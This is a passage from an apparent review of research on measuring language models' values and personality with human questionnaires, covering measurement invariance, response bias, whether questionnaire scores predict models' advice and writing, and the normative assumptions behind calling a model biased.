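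- Same intercepts (scalar invariance). People with equal loyalty give equal answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Only then can researchers compare the groups' average scores.

Suppose one item reads, "People should stand for the national anthem." The law requires people to stand in country A but not in country B. The loading is 0.8 in both, but the intercept is 1.5 in A and 1.0 in B. People with a loyalty of 3 then average 3.9 in A and 3.4 in B. The law causes this half-point gap, since their loyalty is the same.

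Researchers fit this model to every group at once, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts too, and see how much worse the fit becomes. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which introduces these tests to political scientists, gives a common rule. The loadings or intercepts differ too much if a fit index, on which 1 is perfect, drops by more than 0.01 and other measures of fit also get worse. With more than ten countries, some methodologists allow a drop of 0.02.

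Most profiling studies compare a model's average scores with a country's, so they need the strictest condition to hold. Centring the scores helps only if the intercepts differ by the same amount on every item.

### The record among people

The World Values Survey often fails these tests. In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods examined the value scores behind the cultural map. According to Wightman and colleagues, the scores did not even have the same structure and loadings across countries, except among advanced post-industrial democracies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes an earlier attempt with a colleague to test the self-expression index. The countries' answers differed so much that the software could not find a solution.

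*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) tested a related index by Christian Welzel, who co-created the map. The index combines twelve questions about autonomy, equality, personal choice and having a voice in public life. Sokolov divided the survey's countries into ten cultural zones and found that the index did not have the same structure in all of them. For example, the priority people gave to free speech fitted so badly in five zones that Sokolov had to drop it to get a solution.

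The questions on personal choice, which ask whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, did better. All three belonged together in every zone. But the index of fit fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when Sokolov required the loadings to be equal across zones, and to 0.557 when the intercepts had to be equal as well. The initial 1.000 is uninformative, because a model with one construct and three items always fits perfectly. The questions passed only a looser test that allows small differences between zones.

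Several Muslim-majority countries, including Pakistan, Jordan and Morocco, fitted worst. In most of them, acceptance of homosexuality was only loosely related to acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov attributes this to Islamic law treating homosexual acts as a crime but permitting abortion and divorce in some circumstances. A language model's answers could also be only loosely related, but for a different reason. If a company trained its model to support gay rights but stay neutral on abortion, the model's average over the three questions would not describe a general attitude to personal choice.

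Countries can sometimes still be compared when the questions fail a strict test. Sokolov calculated new country averages that allowed for the differences in loadings and intercepts. These correlated with the raw averages at 0.905 to 0.935 in three of the four survey waves compared, and at 0.817 in the other. Raw averages on these questions therefore rank countries roughly correctly, but they don't reliably show which of two similar countries is closer to a model.

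Schwartz's questionnaires have a better record. Wightman and colleagues cite studies that found equal loadings for the short PVQ in the European Social Survey. Sokolov cites later work that found all 19 of Schwartz's narrower values approximately comparable across countries.

The case is weaker for the original MFQ. The Polish study's internal consistency of 0.56 for fairness implies that the six fairness items had an average correlation with one another of only about 0.18. Items so weakly related barely measure a single construct in Poland, let alone the same one in many countries. The MFQ-2 did better, failing its team's test of comparability only on purity.

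### Welzel's reply

Welzel objects that these tests apply the wrong standard. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, the map's other creator, argue that an index should be judged mainly by how it relates to things outside the questionnaire. In their view, if emancipative values go together with democracy as the theory predicts, the index measures something real, even if its items are only loosely related to each other. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that methodologists reject useful indexes because they look only at internal coherence.

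The standard tests assume that an underlying attitude causes all the answers, so the answers should be correlated. Welzel thinks the index of emancipative values instead adds up separate parts, which need not be correlated. A cost-of-living index, for example, combines rent and food prices and remains useful if rents rise while food gets cheaper.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, argue that when nearly everyone in a country chooses the same end of a survey scale, their answers vary too little to correlate strongly with anything else. If 95 per cent of people say that homosexuality is never justifiable, that answer can't be closely related to their varied answers about abortion. The item then fails the test even if everyone understands it the same way. This is another possible explanation for Sokolov's results in Muslim-majority countries.

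Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), reply that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason to treat values as a sum of parts and ignores the disadvantages of doing so. A simulation by Sokolov illustrates one disadvantage, since an index that mixed several distinct attitudes predicted outcomes well but hid important differences between them.

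Welzel's argument makes a failed test less damaging when researchers compare countries, since a measure can be useful without being strictly invariant. It helps much less with comparisons between people and models, because the link between emancipative values and democracy is a fact about human societies and gives no reason to think that a model's score on the same index is linked to anything. By Welzel's criterion, researchers would have to show separately that a model's answers are related to something outside the questionnaire, such as its behaviour.

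### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

The usual invariance tests need many respondents in each group. Since each model has only one default profile, researchers treat a large collection of models as the group. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models, 46 with downloadable weights and ten commercial ones. They wanted to know whether the models' scores differed because of different traits or different response biases.

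Reverse-keyed items can show whether a respondent is answering the content of the questions or just favouring high numbers. On a neuroticism scale, an anxious person agrees with the forward-keyed item "I worry about things" and disagrees with the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool", while a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both.

Let θ be a respondent's trait, b the bias towards high or low numbers, and m the midpoint of the scale. Ignoring noise, the average answers to forward-keyed items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R) are

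F = θ + b

R = (2m − θ) + b

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed items of an anxiety scale that runs from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, and its bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. On a questionnaire with only the forward-keyed items, the model would look very anxious, with a score of 4.2. If the questionnaire had only the reverse-keyed items, scored in the usual way, the model would get 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and look fairly calm.

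The equations also show what makes respondents differ from each other. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high F will have low R, and the correlation ρ between F and R will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R will rise together. When there are enough items for noise to average out, bias accounts for this share of the differences between respondents:

share = (1 + ρ)/2

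Meyer and colleagues gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire, one item at a time, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9 per cent of the differences between people and 84 per cent of those between models. Across all five personality traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of those between models. When the five models that gave every item the same number were excluded, the models' correlations fell to between 0.55 and 0.74, so bias still accounted for about 78 to 87 per cent of their differences.

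### Why biased answers look consistent

The team then added 24 tests of people's willingness to take risks, some questionnaires and some choices between gambles. For each of the 29 tests, they calculated the proportion of reverse-keyed items and how closely the answers to different items were correlated. The correlation between these two figures was −0.95 among models, so models looked less consistent on tests with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items. Among people it was only −0.41.

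This follows from the same equations. Before calculating consistency, researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items, which also flips the bias on those items from +b to −b. The bias therefore makes two items keyed in the same direction look similar and two items keyed in opposite directions look dissimilar. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the bias adds about (1 − 2p)² of its full effect to the average similarity. That is all of it when no items are reversed, a quarter when a quarter are reversed, and nothing when half are.

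On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' internal consistency was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider excellent. On balanced tests it fell to around zero or below, while human answers stayed consistent, as they should if a real trait produced them.

The result held under ten ways of giving the tests, including with the answer scale reversed, and for both larger and smaller downloadable models. The personality results hardly changed when the team left out reverse-keyed items containing a negation, so difficulty with words such as "not" didn't explain the result.

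Better models had less bias. On the tests with reverse-keyed items, bias averaged 0.23 for the commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, and 0.48 for the downloadable ones. It was 0.09 for the average human respondent, but averaging thousands of people cancels out much of their individual bias. On the personality questionnaire, the commercial models were no more biased than the median person for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased for openness and extraversion. The shares of 81 to 90 per cent therefore mostly describe downloadable models with at most 70 billion parameters, many of them much smaller.

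These shares also describe only differences between models. If 56 models were all equally kind and differed only in how much they favoured high numbers, bias would account for all the differences, even though every model was kind. But most of the models' trait scores were close to the midpoint, so the team did not overlook a strong trait that all the models shared.

### Value questionnaires keyed in one direction

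Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk, not values, and the bias could be smaller on moral questions. A chatbot can't go to parties, so when it rates "I like to go to parties", it may have nothing except the scale to base its answer on. It has much more to base an answer on when it judges cruelty. In Kirgis's study, most models rated harmless breaches of convention almost 0 and cruelty much higher, and a simple preference for high or low numbers can't produce that difference.

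But researchers can't measure the bias with the usual value questionnaires, because the MFQ, the MFQ-2 and the main versions of the PVQ have no reverse-keyed items and so provide F but not R. A score of 4.2 could mean a concern of 4.2 with no bias, or a concern of 3.3 with a bias of 0.9, and high internal consistency would not show which. Few researchers report even basic checks. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen tests of models' values or cultural leanings and found that only three came with any reliability statistics.

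Centring removes a bias that is equal on every item, so findings about the order of a model's priorities are safer than findings about how strongly it holds them. But centring can't restore differences that the bias has already erased. Here is an invented model with a bias of 0.9 on a scale that ends at 5:

| | Care | Equality | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real concern | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
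| Recorded score | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Real concern, centred | +0.95 | +0.55 | −0.65 | −0.85 |
| Recorded score, centred | +0.60 | +0.60 | −0.50 | −0.70 |

The model gives care more weight than equality, but both scores are at the top of the scale, so no later calculation can recover the difference from them.

The opposite problem arises when a model gives nearly the same answer to every item. Centring then leaves only tiny differences, which are probably noise but might still correlate strongly with some country's answers.

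Writing balanced value items is hard because the opposite of valuing loyalty could be disliking it or not caring about it. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier remedy, reversing the answer scale for half of the items, but nobody has tested it yet. A preference for high numbers would then raise some answers and lower others. Reversing the scale wouldn't detect a model that favours the word "agree" wherever it appears on the scale.

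### Answers that look good

Reverse-keyed items also can't detect social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Someone who wants to seem kind agrees with "I sympathise with others" and disagrees with "I insult people", as a kind person would. In the equations above, this tendency is part of θ. Meyer and colleagues therefore say that social desirability can't explain the bias they found. A general habit of agreeing doesn't explain it well either, because some models favoured high numbers and others low ones.

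There is separate evidence that training models to follow instructions makes their answers more flattering. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a personality questionnaire to 244 models and compared base models with versions trained this way. The training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. Four of the five traits were also practically one trait among models, with correlations of 0.92 or more, though in people they are distinct enough for psychologists to treat them as separate dimensions. A general tendency to give answers that look good could produce this pattern, since most of these traits have one end that people admire.

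In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for common patterns across a much wider range of questions. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, mental health, values and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, which captured a main pattern of differences in the answers, then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. One component explained 47.1 per cent of the variation. With 45 unrelated scores from 50 respondents, the largest component would explain about 8 per cent.

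To find out what the component meant, the team had three psychology students rate 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the component tended to give higher answers to items about inner experience, such as feelings and mental images, and lower answers to items that make a person look good. The link with social desirability was stronger. Together, the six qualities the students rated explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how items were related to the component.

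Some of these links may be distorted because questionnaires number their answers in different directions. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose standard form runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues kept those numbers, models that scored high on the component were agreeing with statements such as "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". The component would then be closer to measuring how readily a model says that human descriptions in general fit it.

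The team had no human answers to the same 45 questionnaires. Many of the questionnaires are about distress, and anxious people also tend to be sad and to have trouble controlling their emotions, so people's scores would also have a large shared component. The study shows that models' scores on different questionnaires are far from independent, but not that they are less independent than people's.

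The models agreed with each other much more when prompted to answer as a typical human. The variation between models on a typical item was about 2.5 times as large under the ordinary prompt as under the human one. For "I seek out pleasure in life", from a Schwartz values questionnaire, it was almost 16 times as large. The models gave similar answers for a typical human but disagreed about whether the statement applied to themselves. A low score for hedonism may therefore mean only that a model denies feeling pleasure, much as DeepSeek R1 rejected a PVQ portrait because an AI has no ambitions.

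### Whether models have the human structure

The same study offers a rough test of whether value questionnaires have the same structure in models as in people. When Plisiecki and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions from the data, they found two for the MFQ, instead of the theory's five, and three for the Schwartz questionnaire.

Both results may fit the human pattern. The MFQ's two dimensions could be the individualizing and binding groups into which the theory's founders already sort its five foundations. The Schwartz questionnaire's three could be the two dimensions of the Schwartz circle plus a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Also, only 34 models answered all 32 MFQ items and only 35 answered all 30 Schwartz items, which is too few to reveal any but the largest dimensions.

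Finding dimensions in the models' answers isn't strong evidence that a questionnaire measures anything. One of the 45 questionnaires was about "gavagai", a word with no meaning, and their answers to its eight items still had two dimensions.

Researchers can also produce a human-like structure through prompting, as Rozen and colleagues did by telling models which value to emphasise. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that persona prompts raised the internal consistency of models' personality answers to human levels (0.79 to 0.86), but the answers hardly predicted behaviour.

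### Finding what is stable in one model

Response bias doesn't explain every difference between models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten downloadable models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant or how moral the thing named is. Each model rated each word five times, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The researchers divided each rating into five parts:

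rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word part is what the models' ratings have in common, for example that murder is immoral. The model part is a shift in one model's ratings that applies to every word, like the bias b. The model × word part is the remaining difference in how a model rates a particular word. Suppose a model rates "gambling" two points more moral than other models do, and every other word one point more moral. Its bias is one point, and the extra point is specific to gambling.

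These individual views accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant the words were to 34.0 per cent for whether they seemed masculine or feminine. A model's unusual ratings on 13 of the qualities also predicted its unusual ratings on the fourteenth better than other models' ratings did.

Ratings of morality had a substantial bias component, so comparisons of how severely models judge can be misleading. If one model rates most acts as worse than another does, researchers may learn little from the difference about any particular moral concern. They would need to remove each model's general severity and then compare the models' judgments of specific acts.

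This method uses so many different words that it doesn't need reverse-keyed items. The pattern shared across qualities makes it unlikely that the individual views come only from prompt wording, but some may, because each quality had a single prompt. Like centring, the method can't show whether a model that rates everything as more immoral is stricter or just prefers that end of the scale.

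## Whether questionnaire answers predict what a model does

People ask chatbots for help with things like deciding whether to report a colleague or wording a reference letter, and rarely ask them to fill in a questionnaire. A value profile is therefore useful to them only if it helps predict the model's advice, writing or choices. Psychologists call the match between test scores and behaviour in realistic tasks ecological validity.

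People don't always live up to their stated values either. Someone who cares about the climate may still drive to work because the bus takes two hours, and someone who claims to be generous may be flattering themselves. Chetvergov and colleagues note that social psychologists have long studied this gap. But people's test scores predict some of what they do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people with more sexist attitudes judged female job applicants more harshly. A model's answers should likewise predict at least some of what it does.

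### Principles and concrete cases

In an early study, *Are large language models moral hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the MFQ, which is mostly about general principles, and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are about particular acts. Both models were reasonably consistent within each test by human standards, but the values they endorsed on the MFQ contradicted their judgments of the vignettes. Nunes and colleagues called this hypocrisy.

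That word is too strong for the evidence. The two tests cover different things under some of the same labels, such as fairness, so a sincere respondent could score high on one and low on the other. Rating a scene from 0 to 4 is also answering a questionnaire. The study showed that two old models' MFQ answers weren't consistent with their answers on another moral test, but it didn't observe the models doing anything a user would ask for.

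### Moral scores and moral advice

Jung and colleagues used more realistic tasks. They gave the MFQ and two prejudice scales to 17 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each test five times.

They first checked whether the answers were reliable. They reworded every item, reversed the order of the answer options, and changed the colon after "Your answer" to a question mark. These are the shares of MFQ answers that stayed the same:

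| Change | Least consistent model | Most consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Reversed options | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Changed punctuation | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Rewording can slightly change an item's meaning, so people may change their answers too. To measure how often they do, the team recruited 150 Americans to answer the original and reworded versions, and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. Every model's consistency on the reworded MFQ fell within the human range, but that range was wide because it excluded only statistical outliers. Reversing the order of the options shouldn't affect the answers, but every model changed at least 28 per cent of them. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the software drew answers at random.

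The team then asked the models for advice on 227 moral dilemmas. The care, fairness and loyalty dilemmas came from an existing dataset, and the authority and purity dilemmas came from advice forums on Reddit. In one authority dilemma, Julia's boss has deliberately left some colleagues out of an event, and Julia wonders whether to tell them about it. The team counted advice to keep quiet as upholding authority. They used GPT-4o, which was not one of the 17 models, to label which action each reply recommended. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 replies, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 88 per cent of the time.

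A model's behaviour score for a foundation was the share of dilemmas in which its advice upheld that foundation. One model didn't follow the instructions well enough, which left 16:

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest share | Highest share | Difference in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 0.44 | 0.64 | about 7 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 | 0.71 | about 5 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 | 0.46 | about 6 |
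| Authority | 60 | 0.23 | 0.34 | about 7 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.39 | 0.57 | about 8 |

In its advice, Gemma 3 1B upheld care, authority and purity least often. Gemini 2.5 Pro upheld loyalty most often and tied with Llama 3.3 70B for upholding authority most often. The models' MFQ scores did not predict these differences. For each of the five foundations, their correlation with the advice was negative or only weakly positive.

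These results make a strong link unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate one. The models gave such similar advice that only five to eight dilemmas separated the highest model from the lowest on each foundation. GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels 12 per cent of the time, or on about five dilemmas out of 43, although many of its errors probably affected all the models alike. With only 16 models, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.6.

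The correlations also show only whether models with higher loyalty scores, for example, give more loyal advice than other models. If all 16 models put fairness well above authority, their MFQ scores could correctly reflect that and still fail to rank the models correctly on either foundation. The advice did uphold fairness much more often than authority, but the dilemmas for each foundation were different, so the shares can't be compared.

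### Sexism and racism

The results for prejudice were worse. Models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to behave in a more prejudiced way, with negative correlations that ranged from weak to strong.

The correlations between test scores had looked sensible. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. Models that scored higher on authority tended to score higher on "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostility to women (−0.37).

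For the sexism task, each model wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, and the team counted words associated with gender stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and kindness in its letters for women. For the racism task, each model recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who said they were white or Black. The team scored the neighbourhoods on an index of income, unemployment and five other census measures. The areas Qwen 2.5 7B recommended to white users scored 0.86 points higher on average than those it recommended to Black users, and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B had a gap of 3.21. Larger models within a family tended to have lower racism scores and wider gaps.

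Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. If so, the questionnaire mainly measures whether a company has trained its model to reject openly prejudiced statements.

### Replies to real questions

One response to these problems is to write items that are closer to the questions people really ask. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took 104 questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. They recruited 681 people to fill in the 21-item PVQ and rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. A reply became a benevolence item, for example, if people who valued benevolence tended to identify with it.

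This method doesn't rely on anyone's guess about which value a text expresses. But a reply needed a correlation of only 0.3 with a value to be labeled with it, and the researchers checked 520 replies against ten values. Even if no reply had a real connection with any value, about 220 of the 5,200 correlations would be at least that strong by chance. The researchers found 549, so many of the labels probably reflect real connections, but a large minority may not.

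Han and colleagues checked their items against people's questionnaire scores, not against models' behavior. The 44 models they tested still rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. Most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition, much as they do on the PVQ.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used the same replies in a different way. They calculated how likely a model was to write each reply, instead of asking for a rating. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, each given the text before it. This number is tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

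log P(reply) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

A model's benevolence score is the average of these sums over the replies labelled benevolent, with every question counting equally. A higher score means the model would produce such replies more readily.

The team ranked the ten values in this way for eight models with downloadable weights. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.31 with those from the 40-item PVQ, compared with 0.74 between two versions of the PVQ. The correlation ranged from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B. For all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower than they did on the 40-item PVQ.

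Models may look coherent on the PVQ because they can tell what it measures. When asked to identify the value behind each PVQ item, the models averaged 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they averaged only 0.09 when asked to do the same for the replies. The value an item targeted explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's PVQ answers, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. This fell to 43 per cent after the team rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. The drop appeared in five of the eight models, so the evidence is only suggestive.

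Persona prompts also reproduced human differences better on the questionnaire than in reply probabilities. When models answered the PVQ as, say, an older or a left-wing person, their scores mostly moved in the same direction as real differences between Europeans. The average similarity was 0.60, where 1 means exactly the same direction. For the reply probabilities it was −0.03, so a persona that looks realistic on a questionnaire may produce little realistic change in what the model writes.

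These probabilities are an imperfect stand-in for behaviour. They depend on a reply's length and wording as well as its values, and adding logarithms penalises long replies. The main finding held when the team averaged over fragments instead, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of unusual wording. The models also didn't write the replies being scored. When the team mixed each set of five with ten replies that the model had written, the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of 15. This suggests that one reply in each set is about as probable as the model's own, but it doesn't show the same for the other four.

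The labels also limit what we can learn from the replies. They explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of the replies, where chance would give 2 per cent, so there is little reason to expect the 53 per cent found on the PVQ. People's PVQ scores did predict which replies they identified with, and Song and colleagues therefore expect some match in models. But those people rated the replies, while the models were scored on how likely they were to write them, and a person's ratings might not predict their writing very well either.

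### A questionnaire written for models

Human questionnaires might fail because they ask about the wrong traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five consistent groups, which describe an assistant's habits rather than moral values: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution), boldness and verbosity.

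Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and people's ratings was 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and negative for guardedness, at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers suggested slightly less caution than average, but people rated its replies as almost two standard deviations more cautious than average.

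Because the ratings were noisy, even perfect questionnaire scores could have reached correlations of at most 0.55 to 0.78, still well above the observed 0.09. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, so noise is unlikely to explain its result.

Three AI judges also rated the replies. For responsiveness, the models' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, but it is a reason not to validate a questionnaire with AI judges alone. A bias shared by GPT-4o and the tested models probably doesn't explain the weak MFQ results, because it would tend to make the correlations too high.

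### Ratings, choices and free answers

STONIC, the benchmark by Chetvergov and colleagues, compares three ways of responding to the same situations. A model rates possible replies one at a time, chooses between pairs of them in both orders, and writes its own reply. The researchers tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations, including the 104 from Value Portrait.

The leading values changed with the method. Conformity and benevolence led in ratings, self-direction and conformity in choices, and benevolence and security in free answers. On a question about divorce, for example, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and a support network, but preferred a different reply when choosing between pairs. In its own answer, it recommended a lawyer and a plan.

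Models' ratings of replies predicted which replies they chose. Ten of the 17 configurations with usable data met all the researchers' criteria, and a typical configuration among these ten chose the reply it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. The other seven also tended to choose the higher-rated reply but failed at least one criterion. Value rankings from ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with those from choices and 0.43 with those from free answers. Across 14 configurations, the 40-item PVQ had almost no correlation with free answers (0.037).

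The figures for free answers depend on the software that labels the values in them. The main labelling system found no value in almost half the answers, and other systems often disagreed with it. Some of the apparent difference between ratings and free answers may therefore come from the labelling. The comparison of ratings with choices doesn't have this problem, because it uses the model's responses directly.

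The three alternatives differ in what their creators checked:

| | Value Portrait | Questionnaire for models | STONIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Schwartz's ten values | Five assistant habits | Schwartz's ten values |
| Checked | Whether each reply reflects a value | Models' answers about their habits | Models' ratings of replies |
| Against | PVQ scores of 681 people | People's ratings of models' replies | The same models' choices and free answers |
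| Result | 549 correlations above 0.3 in strength | Average correlation of 0.09 | Ratings predicted choices in 10 of 17 configurations |

### When the task may be at fault

A defender of questionnaires can reply that a failed prediction may only show that the researchers chose a task unrelated to what the questionnaire measures, just as a maths test can be useful without predicting how well children swim.

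This is a good objection to parts of the study by Jung and colleagues, most clearly the sexism task. The published list of "communal" words, which the team treats as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose a model writes two 300-word letters that are identical except for the pronouns. The woman's letter uses "her" 12 times, the man's uses "his" ten times and "him" twice, and each has eight other communal words. The woman's letter has 20 communal words and the man's has ten. The pronouns alone would raise the score from 1, which means no stereotyping, to 1.21. All 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, and the pronouns may account for some of the excess over 1.

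Some of the moral dilemmas also fit the MFQ poorly. One purity dilemma is about whether to confront a friend who refuses to shower, while the MFQ's purity items include ones about chastity and God's approval. One loyalty dilemma is about whether to report a colleague who performs badly, while one loyalty item is about pride in one's country's history. Deciding which advice upholds a foundation also requires moral assumptions.

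The objection is weaker against the other studies. Contreras matched four prompts to each trait, though the prompts came from an earlier pool, and Song and colleagues measured the same ten values in both ways. Users also do ask models for advice about colleagues and friends. If a high loyalty score predicts only patriotism, researchers should describe it as a measure of patriotism. Defenders who reject every task after seeing the result make the questionnaire impossible to refute.

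The STONIC results suggest that a model's rating of a reply predicts fairly well whether it will choose that reply over another, but is much less reliable for predicting what the model will write when it isn't given options.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers should choose the tasks before seeing any results and match them to the content of the questionnaire items. A test of loyalty would need many dilemmas about family, friends, employers and country. Researchers could use a pilot study to remove dilemmas on which every model gives the same advice, since these can't reveal differences between models.

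Human participants should fill in the same questionnaire and then do the same tasks as the models. The 144 participants in the study by Jung and colleagues answered only the questionnaires, so nobody knows how well MFQ scores predict the advice people would give on those dilemmas. If the correlation were only 0.2 in people, a weak correlation in models wouldn't reveal much about models in particular.

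The sample of models also has to be larger. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.40, and models from the same company are too similar to count as fully independent. Researchers can use fewer models if they compare thousands of ratings and choices within each one, as Chetvergov and colleagues did. They would still need to vary the order of the options to separate values from response bias, and to have people check how any AI judge scores the free answers.

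Finally, the questionnaire should predict behaviour better than simpler information does. If a model's size and developer predict its advice as well as its MFQ scores do, there is little reason to give it the MFQ.

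## How the choice of comparison group sets a standard

Saying that a model's answers are closer to Sweden's than to Egypt's only describes how they compare. Calling the model biased towards Sweden, misaligned with Egypt or drifting away from ordinary people also implies a standard for how it ought to answer.

Written out in steps, the argument for changing the model is:

1. The model's answers are closer to Sweden's than to Egypt's.
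2. A model's answers ought to be equally close to those of every country.
3. So this model's answers ought to change.

Survey data can support step 1 but not step 2. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume pointed out this gap between "is" and "ought". *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies his point to AI training and argues that getting from "is" to "ought" requires a "normative bridge premise", which no further facts can supply. Step 2 is such a premise. It may be true, but it needs its own argument.

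One reply is to assume a moral framework and use data to fill in the details. For example, a researcher could assume that a model should match the average person, then use a survey to find out what the average person thinks. But the survey wouldn't show that this assumption is right. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks whether the data should include everyone's behaviour or leave out people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable. Researchers who leave these people out must already have a moral standard for identifying them.

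### Bias, drift and ground truth

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias* that bias is a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. Calling a referee biased for favouring one team is a criticism, because the referee has departed from a norm of impartiality. Kelly also allows a neutral sense, in which a coin is biased because it departs from the standard set by a fair coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this neutral sense. If Berker is right, calling a model biased always criticises it. Even if Kelly is right and the description can be neutral, it still needs a standard from which the model departs.

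Some profiling tasks have a right answer. If a researcher asks a model what percentage of Egyptians approve of divorce, the researcher can check the answer against a good survey, and a model that always guesses too low is biased in Kelly's neutral sense. A default profile has no right answer of this kind, because nobody asked the model to describe anyone.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that feedback training may have "corrected" a conservative bias in DaVinci3. The distances show only how the answers moved. Calling that movement a correction assumes that a model should be near the political middle, or at least further from conservatives.

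Kirgis writes that models "overvalue" liberal foundations and "undervalue" conservative ones relative to a baseline of American respondents. Because Kirgis names the baseline, a reader can take these words to mean "rate higher" and "rate lower". The phrase "(possibly) concerning trend of drift" is harder to read as neutral, because drift from one American sample is concerning only if models should stay near it. Kirgis recognises this problem and ends by asking whether matching a human baseline should be the goal.

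*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* calls people's survey answers "ground truth" and a model's distance from them "bias". The researchers told models to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education, and asked how important God was in their lives, from 1 to 10. This makes the terms easier to defend, because a model that rates God as very important when answering as an elderly Chinese man is probably misrepresenting elderly Chinese men.

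The researchers then tried to remove the bias through training. The five groups that Bielik, a Polish model, matched worst were all American, so they trained it on those groups' most common answers to questions about other subjects. Its distance from the five groups fell by an average of 16.8 per cent, but its distance from the 23 Chinese groups rose by an average of 50.2 per cent. Afterwards, the five worst-matched groups were all older Chinese people. The training had raised the model's answers for almost everyone, although Americans average 6.7 on this question and Chinese respondents 2.8.

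A better training method might keep the personas apart, but a default answer is a single number, and if it lies between 2.8 and 6.7, it can move towards one country only by moving away from the other. The researchers accept that different reference populations would lead to different conclusions about which models are biased.

### One model, several averages

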